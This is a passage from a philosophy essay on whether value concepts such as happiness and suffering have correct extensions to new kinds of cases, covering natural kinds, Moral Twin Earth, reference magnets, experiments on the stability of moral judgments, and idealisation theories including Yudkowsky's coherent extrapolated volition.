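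Gem names show the same freedom. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, and when they found blue stones with basically the same structure, they called those topaz too. But they kept "ruby" for red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same structure. A second review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* adds that no consistent policy seems to govern such decisions. Biologists may end up saying that birds are dinosaurs, or that "dinosaur" is not a respectable category.

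These decisions still have limits. Biologists could have counted whales as fish, but they could not rightly have counted them as rodents. Similarly, on Armstrong's view, the concept of happiness could be extended in several ways, but not to include statues.

It is less clear how much the example of jade proves. Levy pointed out that the Chinese sometimes distinguish the two stones. If so, using one word for both may be no more significant than calling koalas bears. Françoise Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, also found LaPorte's account unsatisfactory. She argued that we need to distinguish scientific kinds from common ones, because "jade" had all the marks of a natural-kind term until the 1860s and now covers two different chemical kinds.

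The change in the definition of death may be a better test. A defender of discovery can say that people had always used "death" to mean the irreversible end of a life, and had treated a stopped heart only as a sign of it. That seems right for heart transplant patients. It helps less with someone who will never be conscious again but whose body still breathes unaided, since people who know all the medical facts can disagree about whether his life has ended.

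### Goodness as a natural kind

Richard Boyd made the most detailed attempt to treat a value concept as working like "water". In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), he suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, and the enjoyment of art and ideas. These things form a kind because they tend to support one another. For example, a healthy person finds it easier to keep friends, and friends make an illness easier to bear. No single item is essential to the cluster, just as no single feature is essential to being a tiger.

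On Boyd's theory, our word "good" refers to this cluster if our dealings with the cluster tend to make our beliefs about what is good truer of it over time. For example, a society might start out believing that wives should obey their husbands, see how those marriages turn out, and change its mind. Boyd (1991) held that we have to discover the definition of any such kind, because the causal structure of the world, rather than convention, determines which properties belong to the cluster.

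This would make part of the puzzle about happiness empirical. We could study whether friendship, interest and freedom still support one another in someone whose experience keeps breaking off, and people with severe amnesia might already provide some evidence. If the three no longer supported one another, that would count against calling such a being happy.

Research might also show that the cluster only partly holds together, as Boyd expected of some kinds. When one species is evolving into another, some intermediate populations do not clearly belong to either. Boyd thought that a definition sharp enough to place every one of them would misrepresent how species form. If value concepts work like species, some new cases have no answer to discover.

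### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth to argue against Boyd. Suppose that our use of moral words on Earth depends in the long run on the properties a consequentialist theory describes, which concern how well things turn out. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "good" for the same purposes as we do, such as deciding what to do and judging each other. But they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and their use of these words depends on properties a deontological theory describes, such as whether an act breaks a promise.

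If reference depends on which properties regulate a word's use, then "right" refers to one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth. A visitor from Earth might say that it is right to kill one person to save five, and a native might say that it is not. Both would be speaking truly, and they would not disagree, just as we don't disagree with Twin Earthlings who say that "water" is XYZ. Horgan and Timmons thought this was plainly wrong, because the visitor and the native seem to be arguing about the same thing.

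The case also matters for concepts that have splintered. If Horgan and Timmons correctly describe what Boyd's theory implies, "right" could have two correct extensions to some new kind of act, one for each planet, with opposite verdicts.

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replied that the objection never applied to Boyd. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property only if the property influences people's use of the word in a way that tends to make their beliefs true of that property. So knowing which properties regulate each planet's use isn't enough to tell us what its words refer to. The correction is fair, but we still need to know whether people's beliefs are becoming truer of one property or merely drifting towards another, and new cases have very little history from which to tell.

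Other realists have used David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. For Lewis, a word refers to the property that best combines fit with people's use of the word and naturalness. Suppose people have used a word a hundred times. One property fits all hundred uses but is a jumble like grue, while another fits ninety-five and is highly natural. The word may refer to the second property, in which case five of the uses were mistakes. Philosophers call a property that attracts reference in this way a reference magnet.

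Mark van Roojen applied this to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson later argued that it was the most attractive reply for realists. If moral wrongness is natural enough, the word "wrong" can refer to it on both planets, even though the two populations use the word differently. In that case, the visitor and the native do disagree, and at least one of them is mistaken.

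Naturalness can decide a new case only if one candidate is clearly more natural than the others. In Armstrong's example, counting red things and counting smooth things look equally natural, so naturalness doesn't favor either as the word's meaning. Someone would also have to show that moral properties are natural in the relevant sense. Physicists have good reason to think that electric charge marks a real division in the world, but it is harder to say what would show the same about wrongness. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Robert Williams (2018) explained the stability of "wrong" differently. He held, roughly, that what people mean is whatever makes best sense of them as reasonable thinkers and agents, and he combined this with assumptions about what is morally reasonable. But someone unsure how to extend "wrong" to a new case may be unsure about those same assumptions.

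### Would knowing the referent tell anyone what to do?

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argued that even if reference magnets made everyone mean the same property by "ought", this would not settle what to do. He was responding to Timothy Williamson, who thinks that normative words often express truths that do not depend on our minds, and that we know many of these truths. Sharon Street had objected that another community's word "good" could have picked out a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would make either community's property better. Williamson answered that both communities could still be stating facts. Clarke-Doane agreed, but thought this left the practical problem unsolved.

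He asks us to suppose that we really ought to kill one person to save five. There is also another property, which he calls ought-twin, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. A person could know both facts and still wonder whether to do what she ought to do or what she ought-twin to do. She ought to go by "ought", but she also ought-twin to go by "ought-twin". Even someone who knew everything about the meanings of words could not end her deliberation by telling her which property her word refers to.

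Clarke-Doane doesn't think naturalness can help settle how a value concept extends. If "natural" is a purely descriptive term, it seems irrelevant. He uses Matti Eklund's example of two communities whose words for "tasty" cover different foods. One community's word might pick out a more natural property, perhaps because they like whatever contains a certain chemical element, but we wouldn't conclude that they had better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative term, then there is also a counterpart property, being natural-twin, and the same question comes up about those two properties.

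A realist could reply that it makes no sense to know what you ought to do and then ask what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if knowing what you ought to do "settles" the matter as a further fact, there is a settling-twin too, and if it settles the matter by committing you to act, something other than knowledge has settled it. The argument is powerful, but it applies to every normative fact, including the fact that one ought not to torture people for fun, and many readers will take that as a sign that it is flawed. The example about taste requires fewer assumptions. It suggests that if we found the most natural property near our use of "happiness", we could still ask whether that is the property worth caring about.

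### Correct answers that nature doesn't mark

Moral realism doesn't have to rest on natural kinds. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord pointed out that we defer to scientists about what water is but not about what justice is. People change their minds about justice because their moral theory has changed, and science matters only where that theory makes it relevant. He suggested that if moral words refer to kinds at all, they refer to kinds that matter normatively, which need not be the kinds that explain what causes what. We would then find the correct extension of a value concept through moral argument, and the case of jade would be no objection, because scientific classification would not settle the question.

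Non-naturalists go further. Suikkanen, in *Non Naturalism and Reference*, says they hold that moral properties are as much a part of reality as anything else, but are of their own kind, have no causal effects, do not belong to the subject matter of any science, and can be known without observation. Philosophers often call this robust realism. On this view, it could be a fact that a being without continuity of experience can be happy, even if nothing in past usage, brain science or anyone's considered opinion supports that conclusion.

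The arguments about rules and jade don't refute this view. Its problem is explaining how anyone could find out which extension is correct. A chemist with a sample of the sailor's strange liquid could have detected the difference, because different molecules behave differently. But a moral property without effects can't cause anyone to notice it. If our moral beliefs come from evolution and upbringing, and moral facts influenced neither, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our beliefs matched those facts.

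One way to make the worry precise is to imagine that we had evolved differently and held other moral beliefs. Michael Klenk describes a view on which this possible disagreement with our alternative selves takes away our justification, as disagreement with an equally well-placed colleague might. He doesn't accept the view, arguing that people with a history close to ours would mostly agree with us, and that creatures with a very different history would not be our equals as judges of moral questions. Other defenders of moral knowledge note that few philosophers now think knowledge always requires a causal link to the thing known, and that people plainly recognise some acts as cruel.

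That last reply is more convincing for old cases than for new ones. Even if people can recognise happiness and cruelty reliably, they acquired that ability among human beings with bodies, memories and faces, and this doesn't show that they would be reliable elsewhere. We would test an instrument on new material by comparing its result with some other measurement, but nobody knows what that measurement would be for happiness in a being without continuity of experience. So a robust realist can say that one extension is correct and still be in no better position than anyone else to say which.

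### Do truths about value fit together?

Perhaps we can work out the answer to a new case from the cases we already know, without having to perceive it. In geography, for example, if we know that New York is east of San Francisco, we can infer that San Francisco is west of New York without checking. Matthieu Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* examines whether we can reason similarly about values. It responds to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that language models could overcome gaps and errors in their training data because all true things are connected.

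Queloz calls a body of truths systematic if they don't contradict each other and many of them can be inferred from others. In an example he takes from Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid has a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. If you lose the information that the cross is not in the right-hand column, you can recover it as long as you still know that there is exactly one cross, that it is not in the top or bottom row, and that it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. The more systematic a body of truths is, the more of it you can reconstruct this way.

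Value pluralists think truths about value are different. They hold that there are many basic values, that these can conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Sometimes a single act has features that count for and against it, as when telling a friend the truth would be honest but unkind. In other cases, a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both. If two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false. But you can judge that kindness matters more this time and still be right that honesty required something else, which is why it makes sense to feel regret afterwards.

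If pluralists are right, a missing verdict about value may not follow from the verdicts we have. Queloz adds that we should expect this, because our values come from many traditions thrown together by history and are unlikely to form a neat system. He doesn't conclude that judgments between values are arbitrary, since there can be good reasons to put honesty first on a particular occasion even though no general formula produces the answer.

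The appeal to history should not worry a robust realist, though. It gives a reason to expect our moral *beliefs* to be a patchwork. Whether moral truths are a patchwork too depends on whether they come from our traditions, which robust realists deny. Utilitarians deny pluralism and would say that apparent conflicts between values are really questions about how to produce the most well-being.

Conflict between values also differs from a gap within one. Honesty can conflict with kindness even if both have perfectly sharp boundaries, and a utilitarian who recognises only happiness as a value still needs to know which beings can be happy. Pluralism does not rule out every inference, either. If it is cruel to burn a cat for amusement, it is surely cruel to burn a dog. Queloz claims only that truths about value are at least partly unsystematic, so the question is whether a new case is close enough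 to the old ones for such reasoning to apply. The being without continuity of experience may not be close enough, although the dog is.

### Concepts that different learners share

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a different reason to hope that the world has natural divisions for our concepts to follow. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners, including people and AI systems, will arrive at many of the same concepts if they observe the same world. A tree contains a huge number of molecules, but only a small amount of information about it is relevant to anything far away, so any efficient learner has reason to keep that information and drop the rest.

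In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell gave mathematical conditions under which two learners' concepts must match. One example is the temperature of the air in a sealed jar. Once you know the temperature, observing the left half of the jar gives you no more information about the right half, and you could find the temperature from either half alone. Roughly, if a concept meets both of these conditions, another learner must also be able to express it, provided that learner makes the same predictions and has concepts that explain how the parts are connected.

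Some experimental evidence also supports convergence. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate the numerical codes that one AI model uses for text into the codes that another uses, without showing it the same text in both codes. The program worked for models with different designs and training data. But those models had all learned from human writing, so they may share concepts because people do.

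Happiness may once have come close to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. You could tell roughly how happy someone was from her face, what she said, or how she spent her time with friends. Once the concept has splintered, you can no longer recover the same quantity from each of those signs. The theorem would no longer guarantee that two learners share a concept of happiness that covers the new situation. They might share several narrower concepts, such as smiling and reported satisfaction, and still not know which one to call happiness.

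Even if every learner converged on one boundary, people might have no reason to base their values on it. Biologists from any planet might recognise *Homo sapiens* as a distinct group, but that would not show that pain matters only in humans. Countries also have good reasons to set a clear age of consent, such as sixteen or eighteen, although nothing in nature changes on that birthday. Convergence would help with communication, since a machine that shared our concept of pain would understand an instruction to avoid it, but it would not settle whether the instruction ought to cover more than our concept does.

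In 2026, Armstrong drew a related contrast between revising concepts we use for prediction and revising concepts we use for valuing. Scientists can drop a concept when it stops being useful. They refined the concept of heat, but they abandoned vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, and biology was better for it. An AI system that only had to predict events might do without the concept of a human being and track atoms instead. But a system told to avoid human suffering can't discard "suffering" just because another concept predicts better, since something has to take over its role in the instruction. Armstrong added that unlimited observation and computing power would be enough in principle to get the predictions right, whereas extending values involves moral choices that observation can't settle.

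He is right that failing to predict is no reason to stop caring, but people do sometimes discard value concepts. Many societies once organised much of life around honour, in the sense that required a man to avenge an insult, and have since abandoned it. They did so because they came to think that the killings were terrible and that an insult was not worth a life, not because the concept had stopped predicting how people behave.

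Suffering could turn out to be like jade, a word that covers two different minerals. Researchers might find that "suffering" covers two brain processes that usually occur together but that a new drug can separate. They could then stop using the word in their papers and name each process instead. But a doctor deciding whether to give the drug to a patient would still have to know whether it is enough to stop one process, and which one, and she could not learn that from the discovery that there are two.

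## Do people already hold stable answers about new cases?

Perhaps the doctor could ask people which of the two processes matters. Most of them have never thought about a drug that separates two kinds of suffering, but they may be disposed to give a particular answer once someone describes it. If so, they already have an extension of "suffering" that covers this case, and careful questioning should reveal it. Kripke's objection that what people would say is not the same as what they should say would still apply, but we can first check whether they would say anything definite.

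Psychologists test whether people hold stable answers by asking them the same question more than once and changing only things that shouldn't matter, such as the day, the order of the questions, or the cases they have just seen. If people have a settled answer, they should give it each time.

### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens to a concept when its clear instances become less common. In the experiment closest to our question, 84 Harvard students acted as an ethics board, each approving or rejecting 240 short proposals for scientific studies. The researchers had already sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using ratings from about 350 other people. One ethical proposal asked participants to list cities they would like to visit, an ambiguous one gave them a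 plant that supposedly relieved itching but really caused it, and an unethical one asked them to lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

For half of the students, the three kinds of proposal stayed equally common. For the rest, unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4% after the 96th trial. The first group rejected ambiguous proposals about as often at the end as at the beginning, but the second group rejected more of them at the end, turning down kinds of studies they had earlier approved.

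Six other experiments used simpler concepts. In five, people judged whether dots were blue, and in one, whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue. They still did so when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed. Some of the samples were small (the first experiment analysed 21 students). The researchers tried warnings and payment only with dots, so we don't know whether warning an ethics board would help.

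The leading explanation is range-frequency theory, according to which people judge a case partly by where it falls between the most extreme cases they have met and partly by how it ranks among recent ones. Once most of the proposals about faeces are gone, the itching plant is one of the worst things a student has read lately. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites a later experiment by Levari that supports the theory. He made the remaining instances of the rare category more extreme, so that the ambiguous cases kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. But the paper also cites studies in which people's concept of body size shifted for women and not for men, which the theory doesn't predict. It is also unclear whether the concept changes permanently or goes back once clear cases become common again.

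Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous blood cells, notes in its introduction that people who search for rare targets typically become more reluctant to say they have found one. Telling them after each trial whether they were right can reverse the effect. Nobody tells an ethics board afterward whether it judged a proposal correctly. There is still less to correct the board on a new kind of case, where even the raters might have no firm opinion.

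Outside the laboratory, some concepts have widened to include new technology. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes an analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles published from 1970 to 2018, in which writers came to link "addiction" less with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming. Something like Levari's effect might have contributed, but the abstracts can't show that. Video games also became far more common, and psychologists may have decided, for good reasons, that compulsive gaming resembles compulsive drinking in the ways that matter. Levari and colleagues took no position on whether the widening of concepts like bullying and trauma is good or bad.

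### Defending the opposite view

People might lack a settled boundary for "unethical" but still know where they stand on a particular moral issue. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a trick borrowed from stage magic. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles on a scale from 1 to 9, and the others used the same scale for 12 statements about issues in the Swedish news.

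When a participant turned over the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off it and stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing a different set of statements underneath. The ratings stayed the same, but some of the statements now meant the opposite. For example, a person who had agreed that governments ought to be forbidden to conduct large-scale monitoring of email and internet traffic now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter also asked, "so you do agree that...?"

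Participants noticed about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed news issues at the time. Some later said they had felt something was wrong, and Hall and colleagues counted those reversals as detected too. Even counting these, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Most participants (53%) also argued for the opposite of their original view in at least one explanation, as judged unanimously by three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers.

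People noticed reversals more often when they had chosen a more extreme rating, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals to answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest, but politically active people did better on the news issues. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness, the failure to notice such a swap, in a variety of domains.

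The experiment doesn't establish that the participants had no moral views. Seeing their own mark beside a sentence gave them fairly good evidence that they agreed with it, and they may have assumed that they had misread it the first time. But this doesn't explain why people argued so readily for the new position, or why those with more extreme ratings argued for it more strongly. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to say that half of Swedes have no real attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day. They told everyone about the trick at the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new opinions would have lasted.

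People had seen these questions debated in the news. If they can lose track of their opinions about surveillance within minutes, it seems unlikely that they have firmer ones about whether a being without continuity of experience can be happy. But nearly everyone would probably notice if the sheet said they thought statues were happy. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt that people have settled answers about unclear cases than about clear ones.

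### Philosophers and the order of questions

Even professional philosophers' judgments about moral cases can depend on the order in which they see them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and others pairs of well-known cases in different orders. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. People who saw Push first tended to condemn both actions equally, while those who saw Switch first often accepted diverting the boxcar but condemned pushing the man. Order affected the philosophers as much as the other participants, and this was true even of philosophers with PhDs who worked on ethics.

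The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Philosophers often use the doctrine to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that after all the philosophers had read the same cases, 62% of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When he and Cushman also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%.

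Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether anything would remove the order effect. In it, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects rated the cases. Half had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering each one and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others. Across all participants, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. The effect was no smaller for people who had the extra time, for philosophers, or for philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on these cases. Fifteen seconds falls far short of ideal reflection, but the philosophers with stable opinions had presumably thought about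 the cases for years.

Wording made an even larger difference. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some people and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the question described how many people would "die", but only 32% did when it described the same outcomes as people being "saved". The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this could be rational, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have affected the first and second questions equally, but it had a weaker effect on the second, as if people were adjusting to their first answer.

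The earlier finding that order affects whether philosophers endorse double effect did not replicate. In the larger study, 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. So the evidence that order affects verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it affects philosophers' principles. Order also affects some verdicts more than others, and people seem to have a fairly steady view about pushing a man to his death. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the average rating for Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating for Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2.

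Philosophers' judgments about a new kind of case may depend on which cases they met first. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, the sidetrack curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body didn't stop it. Many philosophers think you may divert the trolley here too. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested that they might think otherwise if they had first met a looping case alongside something like Push. When he taught undergraduates in that order, most of those who offered an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one man in either case. Similarly, Mark Wilson's islanders call an aeroplane a bird only if they first see one in flight. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, though, and Schwitzgebel replied that a preliminary look at published papers had turned up no strong link between the order in which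 authors present the cases and their conclusions.

### Answers that stay the same

The best evidence for settled answers comes from studies that repeat a question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, among dozens of others, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make the repeats harder to recognise.

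People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time for three of the pairs and 86 to 88% of the time for the other three. Even the lower rates are well above chance. In twenty coin tosses, the more frequent side comes up about 59% of the time on average, because one side usually comes out slightly ahead. Earlier work on sacrificial dilemmas like Push found similar consistency, with 8 to 20% of participants switching sides on a later occasion.

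In one of the pairs with 99% stability, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B would gain 5. A also had two elderly dependants while B had none, had waited longer, and had a normal weight while B was overweight. B's only clear advantage was that he could work ten more hours a week. Almost any sensible rule would give A the kidney. In one of the less stable pairs, A would gain slightly more years and had one more dependant, but B had waited longer and could work three times as many hours. For this pair, a rule that favours years of life and a rule that favours waiting time give different answers.

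People's answers were most stable when the features all supported the same answer, so nobody had to decide which feature mattered. When the features supported different answers, people disagreed with each other and more often contradicted themselves. The difference between these two situations closely resembles the difference between an old case and a new one that has only some of a concept's usual features.

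Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same pattern in a larger group. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and described each patient by eight features. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when the features conflicted. They also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate the weight that person gave each feature. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less closely the two models matched. Some people came to rely on fewer features as the study went on, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or had become bored.

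The kidney patients combined familiar features, such as years of life and dependants, in unfamiliar ways, so they were not a new kind of case. If such combinations make people less consistent, people will probably be even less consistent about a being that lacks a feature every happy person has had, although this is also an extrapolation.

### Noise, construction and context

Someone may give different answers to the same moral question for three main reasons. She may have a settled answer but sometimes fail to give it, because she is tired or misreads the question. She may have no answer until someone asks, and construct one from whatever comes to mind, including the wording of the question and what she has just said. Or her concept may shift with context, so that "unethical" covers more when most of the proposals she sees are harmless.

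These explanations make different predictions about what happens if researchers repeat a question many times, shuffle the order and average the answers.

| Explanation | Repeated in random order and averaged | Asked among different cases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a settled answer | The average approaches the settled answer | The average stays the same |
| An answer constructed when asked | The average depends on the wording and mix of questions, or an early answer sticks | The average can change with whatever comes to mind |
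| A concept that shifts with context | The average blends the answers that belong to different contexts | The average shifts in a predictable direction |

If people's answers vary because of noise, averaging works very well. Suppose a person has a settled answer but departs from it 14% of the time, each time independently. If we ask her nine times and take the majority answer, it will be wrong only about once in 240 attempts. Noise should also increase when a person's reasons nearly balance, because a small lapse can then change her answer. That fits the kidney studies, in which people were less consistent about pairs they found difficult.

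But noise alone doesn't explain why the models in the study by Keswani and colleagues drifted further apart as the gap between sessions grew. Random slips should be as common after an hour as after a week. Noise explains the ethics board results even less well, because only the students whose mix of proposals changed showed any drift, and they drifted in one direction.

If context or construction is responsible, shuffling the questions will still produce an average, but the average won't be anyone's settled answer. In the larger philosophers' study, 24% of people rated Push and Switch the same in one order and 45% did in the other. With equal numbers in each order, the combined figure would be about 35%, and asking more people would make it more precise. But that figure depends on half of the people seeing each case first, and nobody has reason to think half is the correct proportion. The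 same applies to labels people supply to train an AI system, where the wording of the task can affect what the system learns.

Context and construction are harder to tell apart. The widening of "unethical" as clear cases became rare looks like an effect of context, because range-frequency theory predicts its direction, and people narrowed what they called blue when blue dots became more common. If this is right, people should return to their old standard once clear cases become common again. The arguments people gave for positions they hadn't chosen look more like construction. So does the philosophers' tendency to condemn Switch after condemning Push, perhaps because they wanted to be consistent with the answer they had just given.

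Answers can also look settled when people only constructed them on being asked. If a person makes up her mind about a case in the first session and remembers her answer in the second, she will seem very reliable, although she might have started out the other way. Armstrong's Yugoslav nationalist, for example, might have made up his ranking in the first interview and then repeated it every week. To detect this, researchers would have to vary which questions different people see first, not just reshuffle them for the same person.

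However, an answer can be stable even if people construct it on the spot. Few people have memorized the answer to 68 + 57, but they work it out when asked and get 125, whatever other sums they have just done. Hall and colleagues similarly argued that whether an attitude was stored or created on the spot implies little about how stable it is. A new verdict about happiness could be stable in the same way if people with different starting points reliably reached the same answer. The experiments on moral judgment give little reason to expect this when the features of a case conflict, although they don't rule it out for every new case.

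Even a real change over time may not be an error. A person who sees a hundred pairs of patients may realise that she had been giving too much weight to whether they drank. Averaging her early and late answers would then mix her considered view with one she has rejected. Keswani and colleagues point out that records of people's choices don't show how or why their preferences changed, which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's finding about separating values from mistakes. Somebody would have to ask the person for her reasons and judge whether they were good.

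### Stability and correctness

None of these experiments tested whether a moral judgment was true. An observer who has recently seen few cancerous blood cells may become more or less willing to call a cell cancerous, but what she has seen doesn't affect whether the cell is cancerous. A moral realist can say that people detect happiness or wrongness just as unreliably, and that this is why their answers shift.

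But a laboratory can check the cell with another test. Happiness has no such check, so averaging people's answers would help only if their errors fell on both sides of the truth. If everyone's judgment leans the same way, as it did among students who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals, a larger sample will give a more precise wrong answer. When a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about order effects so they could correct for them, he replied that their answers might stabilise and still miss the moral truth.

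Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is correct. People in Britain would say you should drive on the left, whatever day you asked them and whatever question came before, but they are reporting a convention that could easily have been different. Some of the most stable moral answers could also reflect convention. In a society where everyone has learned that a man must avenge an insult, people might give the same verdict in all ten sessions. A researcher could then predict what they would say about an insult delivered by telephone, but she would not know whether it ought to be avenged.

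## Would better-informed, more reflective people supply the answer?

Someone who believes that a man must avenge an insult might change his mind if he learned how many people the last feud had killed, or if he thought it over when he wasn't angry. Perhaps we should define what people value as what they would value with more information, better reasoning or more reflection, an approach called idealisation. This would discount the order effects and careless slips in people's actual judgments. It might also give an answer about cases that nobody has considered, since we can ask what people would think of a being without continuity of experience if they understood it perfectly.

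### Four ways to idealise

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine them all vividly. This observer has no interests or passions that favour anyone in particular, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's theory, for an act to be right is simply for any such observer to be disposed to approve of it. A doctor who knew everything about your leg would discover a fracture that was already there, but Firth's observer doesn't discover rightness in this way.

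Peter Railton applied the idea to one person's good in the 1980s, and idealised that person instead of an impartial observer. On his theory, something is good for you if you would want your actual self to want or pursue it, were you fully and vividly informed about yourself and your situation and made no errors in reasoning. The theory refers to your actual self because someone who knew everything would have no use for a dictionary but would want her ignorant self to own one. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these "full-information theories" to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the people to ask about two options are those fully acquainted with both. Sobel stresses that on these theories the informed desire makes the thing good and isn't just a reliable sign that it is.

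In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that you have a reason to do something if your fully rational self would want you to do it, and that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things for the same circumstances. His theory requires this agreement. If fully rational people went on disagreeing about whether to create beings without continuity of experience, there would be no reason of this kind for or against creating them.

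In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on an idealised version of what people want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wanted to help would give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the system to do something similar for all of humanity, by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in each other's company. The system would then act where those wishes agreed.

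Becoming more like the person you wish you were can change much more than a mistaken belief about a box. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became more like that person, his decision would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore did not count killing Steve as something Fred wants in the relevant sense.

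He did not intend to settle disagreements by majority vote either. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the system was supposed to stop safely instead of guessing.

It is less clear whether Yudkowsky thought this procedure would find a fact or create one. He allowed for moral discovery, since the extrapolated people would find and accept any argument that would convince every open-minded person who heard it. But he thought this unlikely, and expected that people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He added in a mailing list message that humanity's collective volition is not something external that a separate AI system tries to satisfy.

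Extrapolated volition, a moral theory based on the same idea, identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating your mind as it actually is now. What is right is then a fact about you, though you can be wrong about it. It doesn't change whenever you do. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because the extrapolation starts from your mind as it was before the pill.

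### Could one person compare all the lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that full-information theories are unworkable, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also attacked them. Both doubted that anyone could have what Rosati calls a "birds-eye point of view", from which they could see every possible life and judge their options well, because some experiences are available only to people who have missed others.

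Sobel's example was a first kiss. An advisor who wanted to compare all the first kisses you might have would need to know what each would be like for you. But once she had experienced a few, she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. A better memory or a faster brain wouldn't help, because she would still have had the earlier kisses. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general claim that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

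The difficulty is worse for the being without continuity of experience. To compare its life with an ordinary one, an advisor would have to remember what both were like. If she remembers the being's life from the inside, her memory joins its moments together and gives it the continuity it was supposed to lack. If she doesn't remember it, she has nothing to compare. We could wipe her memory after each life and let her leave notes, but then she would be comparing descriptions, which we can already do.

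Defenders of full-information theories can reply that an advisor rarely needs to know every possible life. Someone choosing between two jobs needs to know what those two jobs would be like. Defenders can also accept that some lives have no exact ranking. A definition of baldness can be good even though it leaves some cases undecided, and a theory of well-being such as Railton's might be no worse for leaving some comparisons open.

 

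But this reply gives up the comparisons we wanted help with. People can compare two ordinary jobs fairly well without an ideal advisor. They want an advisor for comparisons involving beings whose inner lives, if they have any, are unlike anything a single person could have and remember.

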